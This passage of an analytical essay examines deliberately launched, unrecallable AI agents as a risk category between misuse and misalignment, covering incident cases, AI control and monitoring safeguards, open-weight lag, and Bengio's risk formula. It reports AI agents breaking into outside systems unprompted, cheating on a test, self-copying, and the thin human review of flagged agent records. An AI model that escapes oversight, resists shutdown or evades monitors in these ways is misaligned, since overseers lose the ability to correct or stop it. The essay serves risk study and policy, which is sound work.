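Reckless launches also resemble accidents. In the comments on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an accident needn't excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

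Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. No one wanted the crash, but it happened because people had deliberately removed a safeguard. An owner who turns off the approval step for an unattended agent is in a similar position.

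Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse also has a gap, because it compares the user's intent with the developer's. If someone trains a model from scratch and releases it to do harm, the developer intended the harm, so it isn't misuse. It isn't misalignment either, which they define as the AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The gap matters little for a company planning how to protect its own models, but it matters more if the head of an AI company launches an agent, since it is then unclear whose intent counts as the developer's.

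### Misalignment, because the agent's goals clash with everyone else's

Whether an AI is misaligned depends on whose goals it is supposed to share. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI as aligned to a party if it "pursues the objectives that party intends to pursue". By this definition, an agent that carries out its launcher's genocidal order is aligned to the launcher and misaligned with everyone else. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that an AI can be misaligned with developers, users or society, depending on the context.

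This is true, but it makes almost any successful misuse a case of misalignment. The agents that stole personnel records in Taiwan were misaligned with Taiwan's government, but saying so adds nothing to the fact that spies or criminals sent them.

A better argument is that the agent's goals may also differ from the launcher's. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A launcher who trained an agent on a practice network could similarly find that the agent had learned to attack something other than the intended target. Anyone would be unlikely to notice and correct this if the launcher had already given up the means to do so.

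Removing a model's refusals might make this worse. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They classify this as misuse, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition, because the people training the model need not have intended to compromise anything. If the effects of retraining can spread this way, an agent whose launcher trains it to be ruthless towards strangers may become ruthless towards the launcher too.

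Someone who launches an agent with a harmless goal can't be sure it will act harmlessly. Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without malicious requests and found that unethical actions were common. Safety instructions and guardrails worked unreliably or not very well. The researchers built some temptation into every scenario, such as time pressure or a threat of shutdown, so the results can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But they suggest that adding "don't hurt anyone" to a survival agent's instructions would be weak protection.

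Misalignment may explain what an agent does weeks after its launch, but it is a poor explanation of why the agent was loose in the first place, since someone launched it deliberately.

### A third category, because the launcher gives up control

People who write about misuse usually have in mind a user who stays in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that catastrophic misuse seems to require an AI aligned well enough for its operators to control, since otherwise they couldn't carry out their plans. People who write about misalignment usually have in mind a developer who wanted control and lost it. Uuk and colleagues say that an AI may escape oversight through unintended behaviour or deliberate design, but they study only the former. Someone who launches an agent and throws away the password fits neither description, because they give up control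 on purpose.

This gap is real, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone who launches an AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mainly consider people who want to seize power, and a dictator needs an AI that obeys for years. Someone who wants to kill a great many people needs much less obedience, because an agent that ignores half its instructions might still kill people.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and treats it as relative to the person and to the level of the goal. By that definition, a misanthrope who can't stop an agent could still be in control of what they most care about if the agent reliably does the harm they wanted, though everyone else would have lost control. "Misuse" describes this case well enough.

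"Misuse" describes a successionist or a prankster badly, because they give up control without wanting the harm. A third category seems justified for them. It would cover anyone who knowingly makes an agent impossible to recall, whatever they hope it will do next.

Shah and colleagues would probably see no need for a new category. They say their categories are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and that combining the safeguards for each should still help in mixed cases. This is sensible advice for a company, but it helps much less when the person launching the AI has a model with open weights.

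### Who wanted the harm, and who can stop it

Sorting the cases by whether the launcher wanted the harm and whether the launcher can still stop the agent separates them better than the usual labels do. Several of the entries below aren't AI agents, and some are hypothetical, but they help illustrate each combination.

| | Launcher can still stop it | Launcher can't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Launcher wanted the harm** | Espionage with Claude Code; the break-ins in Mexico and Taiwan; the "Skynet" mining agent; WannaCry, Conficker and Mirai at first | NotPetya; later WannaCry, Conficker and Mirai; Aum's nerve gas, once released |
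| **Launcher didn't want the harm** | ChaosGPT, probably; MJ Rathbun; the self-copying experiments; the break-ins at Hugging Face, in Anthropic's and Meta's tests, and at Medicare; the gym booking | The Morris worm; Welchia; perhaps Slammer; GLM-5.2's published weights; a successionist's agent or a self-copying Automaton agent, if anyone released one |

ChaosGPT is in the lower row because its owner seems to have been joking. If the owner had been serious, it would belong one row higher, even with identical instructions. Testing an agent therefore cannot settle which row it belongs in, and investigators would need evidence about its owner.

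The self-copying experiments are in the lower row for a different reason. The researchers did order the agents to break into computers, but only computers that the researchers owned.

"Can still stop it" overstates the control that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had, because they didn't notice in time what their agents were doing. Welchia is in the right-hand column even though its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, because a preset date doesn't let anyone stop the worm sooner. Slammer's row is a guess, because nobody knows who wrote it or why.

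Some cases move from one column to the other because the creators lose control after release. WannaCry's creators could have stopped most of the first version's spread by registering the web address it checked, but not the spread of the versions without that check. Conficker's and Mirai's creators also lost control only later. An arrest could have the same effect if police jail the only person who knows an agent's password and that person won't reveal it. The agent would then move to the right-hand column even though its code and behavior hadn't changed.

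Every AI agent known to have run outside a laboratory is on the left. On the right are worms, a nerve gas, a set of published weights and some agents that may never exist. An AI agent that someone deliberately launched, in the full sense, would be the first actual agent on the right.

The grid leaves out how much harm an agent does and how long it lasts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades loss of control on both. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, a "deviation" is mild and easy to end, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but easy to end, and a "strict" one is severe and hard to end. None of these degrees fits a replicator that survived on cheap television boxes for years, which would be mild but hard to end, even though this is one of the more plausible results of a reckless launch.

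### Which safeguards still work

The choice of category affects which safeguards people build. The Google DeepMind plan deals with misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting the riskiest abilities to approved users, monitoring what users do, and protecting the weights from theft. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues would supervise training better. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and limit its access, an approach often called AI control.

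How well these measures work depends on where the launcher gets the model:

| Safeguard | Launcher rents a model | Launcher has open weights | Launcher works for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Helps until someone tricks the model | Launcher can train it away | Launcher may have a version without it |
| Screening and monitoring users | Can catch the launcher | Nobody is there to do it | Helps only if it includes staff |
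| Restricting access to the weights | Helps against theft | Too late | Probably the best protection |
| AI control | Provider can apply some of it | Launcher can leave it out | Helps if no one person can turn it off |
| Protecting likely targets | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Better alignment training won't reliably stop a hostile owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use a narrow sense of alignment, in which an AI is aligned if it "tries to do what its designers/users want it to do", and the person who launches it is a user. Developers can instead align a model to their own wishes so that it refuses some users, which is worth doing mainly for models that users rent rather than own.

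Hendrycks and colleagues recommend offering dangerous abilities only through cloud services and checking who the customers are. This would seriously hinder a misanthrope who rents a model, but it would do little to stop reckless launchers. The owner of MJ Rathbun, for example, intended no crime and would probably have passed any check. Nor would it affect someone who runs open weights at home. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore also require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before publishing it.

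Control measures such as monitoring an agent's actions and limiting its permissions may help a laboratory catch an agent trying to escape, but someone who wants the agent to escape won't install them. They are more useful against an insider. Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can access a model's weights on their own, which would make it harder for a successionist employee to act alone. This limit would be more effective if it also applied to executives.

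The categories also affect what researchers study. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards the risk but had serious limitations. They left out loss of control that people intend, so their verdict doesn't apply to deliberate launches. Chen and colleagues likewise excluded malicious requests from their tests. Both choices are reasonable for studying accidents, but if researchers on misuse assume that the user stays in charge, hardly anyone will test what happens when a person gives an agent what it needs to succeed and then leaves it. Uuk and colleagues do point out that measuring how well models can copy themselves or persuade people is relevant to misuse as well.

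After a launch, the launcher's motive matters less than whether they can still stop the agent. If they can, finding them may be enough to end the attack. If they can't, responders have to find the machines running the agent, disconnect them and close the security holes. Arresting the launcher then only prevents that person from launching another agent.

The safeguards in the last row of the table, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as societal resilience, don't depend on anyone classifying the launch correctly. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Organisations can divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, or keep offline backups to rebuild from. These measures would help against an agent launched by a misanthrope or a prankster, or one that OpenAI had lost track of. But Bengio and colleagues warn that there is little evidence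 so far about how well most such measures work against AI.

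## Whether deliberate launches bring rogue AI sooner, and how much risk they add

Divided networks and offline backups would be worth having even if nobody ever launched an AI on purpose. Measures aimed at deliberate launches, such as identity checks on people who rent models, are harder to justify if accidents would produce the same rogue AI at about the same time. The value of these measures depends on how much sooner deliberate launches would bring a rogue AI and how much they would raise the chance of catastrophe.

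### The launcher's head start

Bengio claims that the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person who wants one. The obvious argument for this is that someone who launches one deliberately doesn't have to wait for a model to develop bad goals. They may also get by with a weaker model, because the agent doesn't have to escape or obtain its own weights and a computer to run them on.

It helps to measure the launcher's assistance in months of AI progress. Suppose a model would have to be as good as the leading models of December 2027 to get loose unaided, and that a launcher's help makes up for eight months of progress. The launcher then needs a model at the level of April 2027. If outsiders get models of that level six months late, they have one in October 2027, two months before the accident becomes possible. If the help is worth only three months, they have to wait until March 2028, and the accident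 can happen first. On capability alone, the launcher is ahead if:

months of progress the help is worth > months outsiders have to wait

This slightly understates the launcher's effect, because an accident also requires a model that tries to escape. Nobody has measured how many months sooner a launcher's help would bring rogue AI, but several groups have measured how long a launcher would have to wait.

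### How long outsiders wait

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones run from about three months to ten. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Raschka counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026.

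Hacking matters more than general ability for an agent that has to survive where nobody wants it, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks, but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But it is probably more relevant to a deliberate launch, because a launched agent would have to complete many steps by itself.

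AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. It may not have narrowed since. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the US government's testers found a similarly long lag for another Chinese model in April 2026.

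An average can mislead if progress comes in jumps. That same month, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still significantly below the latest leading models.

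These figures probably understate the wait, because they generally start from a closed model's release, and the company's staff may have been using the model for some time before that. People who want to run an agent at home may wait even longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year.

So a launcher who relies on published weights probably has to give the AI help equivalent to at least half a year of progress to get ahead of the laboratories. That much help is conceivable, since a launcher can do much of the work by hand, but it is a lot to assume.

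### What happened first

In April 2023, more than three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone was already willing to give an AI agent, ChaosGPT, a terrible goal. But ChaosGPT was too weak to do harm, and the first agents to do serious damage without anyone ordering it belonged to AI companies.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the events of 2026 the first real "bounded" (severe but containable) loss-of-control incidents. All of them began with models that companies were using internally. They would hardly count as loss of control under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025, spies had ordered AI agents to break into computers, but the spies kept control of them.

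The order of events therefore counts against Bengio's claim so far, but not very heavily, because companies have to explain themselves when a victim notices, whereas someone who deliberately launches an AI has every reason to stay silent. Outsiders had also had little time, since GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the month of the Medicare breach.

Pistillo and colleagues give reasons to expect more accidents inside companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records. The companies expect agents to be developing their own successors in 2027 or 2028, with no person directing or approving the work. A misaligned agent in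 that position could pass its faults on to the next model.

Bengio's claim is more plausible for insiders and thieves, because they don't have to wait for weights to be published. An employee may already have access to the strongest model. With so little human review, a deliberate launch could go unnoticed just as an accident could, since one more agent among 30,000 looks like another experiment. Automated monitors might catch it, but an agent doing what an employee asked may look less suspicious than one acting on its own.

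Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the position of its designers. Thieves have a strong incentive, since training a leading model cost around $100 million when they wrote. Even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have had severe breaches. But a thief able to rob a leading laboratory is more likely to be a state than a lone misanthrope, and most states would want to keep control of the model.

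### Sooner without being first

Launches can bring the first rogue AI forward even if accidents usually get there first. Suppose that accidents would produce a rogue AI at a rate of 0.1 a year and deliberate launches at a rate of 0.05, and that the rates are constant and independent. Then:

average wait = 1 ÷ (accident rate + launch rate)

With accidents alone, the average wait for the first rogue AI is 10 years. Adding launches raises the combined rate to 0.15 a year, which cuts the average wait to 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 years. Launches make up a third of that rate, so a third of first arrivals would be deliberate and the rest would be accidents.

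The lag before outsiders get open models makes little difference at these rates. If launchers have to start six months after the laboratories, the average wait for rogue AI is 6.8 years and launches still come first 32% of the time. The delay matters much more if the laboratories have frequent accidents. With two accidents and one launch a year, the same six months would mean that launches come first only 12% of the time and bring the average date forward by less than a month.

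If laboratories become much safer, deliberate launches will account for a larger share of the remaining risk. If accidents were the only route to rogue AI, cutting their rate from 0.1 a year to 0.01 would raise the average wait from 10 years to 100. With launches still at 0.05 a year, the average wait would be under 17 years, and the first rogue AI would come from a deliberate launch in five cases out of six.

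Real rates wouldn't stay constant, because models keep improving. They also wouldn't be independent. A bad accident might reduce launches by persuading governments to restrict open weights, or increase them by giving more people the idea.

Rogue AIs also aren't equally dangerous. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, whereas a misanthrope's agent would be trying to kill people. If deliberate launches produced a third of rogue AIs and accidents produced the rest, and 10% of launches but 2% of accidents became catastrophes, launches would account for about 70% of catastrophes. The 10% figure might be much lower if the launched models were weaker.

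### Bengio's four statements

Bengio proposes a way to estimate the total risk in his FAQ. He asks experts for the probability of four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way:

- **A:** Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
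- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. It might have a strong goal of self-preservation, for example, or develop harmful subgoals.
- **D:** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

He combines them like this:

risk of catastrophe = P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

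The product (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C) is the chance that nobody does B or C, so one minus that product is the chance that somebody does at least one of them. The other two terms are the chance that the AI exists and the chance that the defences fail.

To find what intentional harm adds, set P_B to zero and subtract the result from the total. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

risk added by B = P_A × P_B × (1 − P_C) × (1 − P_D)

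The term (1 − P_C) appears because B changes the outcome only if C wouldn't have happened anyway. Take P_A and P_D as 0.5 and P_B as 0.9, all purely for illustration:

| P_C | Total risk | Risk without B | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24.75% | 22.5% | 2.25 points |
| 0.5 | 23.75% | 12.5% | 11.25 points |
| 0.2 | 23% | 5% | 18 points |

People with terrible intentions add only about 2 percentage points to the total risk if C is almost certain, but they add 18, which is most of the total, if careful work makes C unlikely. Cutting P_C from 0.9 to 0.2 would be an enormous achievement, but in the second column it lowers the total risk by less than 2 points, because somebody will probably do B instead.

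That result depends heavily on P_B. If P_B were 0.1, the same achievement would cut the total from about 23% to 7%, and B would add at most 2 percentage points in any of these rows.

A P_B of 0.9 is less extreme than it sounds, since B requires only that somebody give the instruction. If ChaosGPT had been superhuman, its owner would have counted, whether or not the instruction was a joke. D covers whether the attempt succeeds. Someone as sceptical about apocalyptic terrorists as Kallenborn and Ackerman could therefore accept a high P_B and still think the risk is small, by setting P_D close to 1.

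Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This is right only if people willing to launch a rogue AI are rare. In the earlier illustration, with a billion people having access and 10 expected launchers, cutting access to a million people leaves 0.01 expected launchers, so P_B falls from nearly 1 to about 0.01, a hundredfold reduction. If there were 1,000 expected launchers, the same restriction would leave one expected launcher, and P_B would still be about 0.63. Restricting access also does little about C if the companies whose agents have been getting out keep their access.

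### Problems with the formula

Bengio multiplies (1 − P_B) by (1 − P_C), which treats B and C as independent, but cheap access and weak regulation would make both more likely. If each has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, there is a 75% chance of at least one. If they always happen together, the chance is 50%, the same as for C alone. He partly allows for this by suggesting that people average the result over many sets of values, perhaps from a poll. Averaging would help if respondents who gave a high P_B also tended to give a high P_C.

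The single term for defences is a bigger problem. Defenders might do better against intentional attacks, because most launchers would have older models, or worse, because an attacker can choose the moment. With separate terms for the two routes:

risk added by B = P_A × P_B(1 − P_D for B) × (1 − P_C(1 − P_D for C))

If P_A stays at 0.5, P_B at 0.9 and P_C at 0.2, and defences work 90% of the time against B but only 50% of the time against C, intentional harm adds about 4 points, compared with 18 under the single term. If defences worked only 10% of the time against B, it would add about 36. Knowing how well defences work against each route would therefore be more useful than a precise value for P_B.

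B also differs from a deliberate launch. A dictator who orders an obedient AI to commit genocide, and can call it off, does B without launching an AI that is beyond control. But C already includes many successionist and reckless launchers.

Moving those people out of C can change the answer a lot. In the table's first row, P_C is 0.9, which could come from a 0.8 chance that someone does C knowingly and an independent 0.5 chance that someone does it unwittingly. Counting the knowing cases as deliberate would then raise the contribution of intentional harm and reckless launches from about 2 points to 12.

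Statement A has the opposite effect, making deliberate launches look like a larger part of the danger than they probably are. It concerns an AI that a midsize company could afford, but a superhuman AI would presumably exist first at a few very rich companies, and an accident there could happen before the formula applies.

### When alignment helps the wrong people

Work to prevent accidents might also make intentional harm easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that several popular alignment methods probably have this effect, because they make an AI predictable enough for someone planning harm to rely on.

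In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, another model does the comparing. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest. Someone with the model's weights can use any of these methods to make it more ruthless instead. The paper that introduced constitutional AI acknowledges that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

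Safety researchers want AIs that let people correct them by changing their goals, but an AI that accepts any new goal will also accept one from someone who wants to launch it to act autonomously.

In Bengio's formula, the trade-off would show up mainly in P_D, since B covers whether the AI is given the instructions, not how competently it carries them out. Suppose better alignment cuts P_C from 0.9 to 0.2 but makes intentional plans workable enough that P_D falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With P_A at 0.5, the total risk rises from about 25% to 28% if P_B is 0.9, but falls from about 23% to 8% if P_B is 0.1.

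The fall in P_D is made up. I wouldn't take the first result as a reason to leave models misaligned, because the alignment methods are public and a launcher with open weights could apply them even if the developer hadn't. The trade-off also matters most for long, detailed plans, which many launchers wouldn't need.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is inevitable either. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power itself, yet still not reliably help people who want to seize it. Making models harder to manipulate with cunning prompts should reduce misuse, and there is no obvious way it would directly cause a new catastrophe. They are most hopeful about "uniform improvements", which reduce one risk without raising the other. Their examples include slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments, checking who customers are, and making it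 clearer who is liable for harm. Most of these would work better on companies than on a person with a downloaded model, but they could still affect what that person can download.

### What the evidence says about the numbers

Better evidence about accidents would help to estimate P_C, but the October 2026 review of that evidence can't supply a number, because Uuk and colleagues say their verdict of "weakly plausible" isn't a probability. They also searched for studies only up to August 2025, so the review leaves out the break-ins of 2026. Their main criticism of the evidence is that experiments were too artificial to show what would happen in real use. The break-ins partly address that criticism, at least on whether agents will attack outside systems without being told to.

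The review covers eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, but launchers don't need all of them. Self-preservation, strategic deception and a tendency to exploit flaws in the training reward matter mainly for accidents, since a launcher can ask for the behaviour directly. According to the review, the evidence is slightly against models having situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and where they are running), but a launcher could put much of that information in the instructions.

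Agency, persuasion and self-copying matter more for a launch. Uuk and colleagues rated agency and persuasion weakly plausible. They rated self-copying only "speculative" because the results of the Fudan team's study and AISI's RepliBench conflicted. The self-copying rating is out of date, since it leaves out the 2026 experiments by Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic.

Expert opinion doesn't fill the gap. Bengio tried his poll on AI researchers and wrote that their answers suggested the missing pieces of superhuman AI might arrive within a decade, but the FAQ doesn't give their figures for statements B or C. Neither Uuk and colleagues nor Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung estimate how much of the risk comes from deliberate launches and how much from accidents. A new round of Bengio's poll could produce such an estimate if it split statement C in two, with one statement about people who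 knowingly set an AI loose and another about people who do so by mistake, and asked about defences against each.
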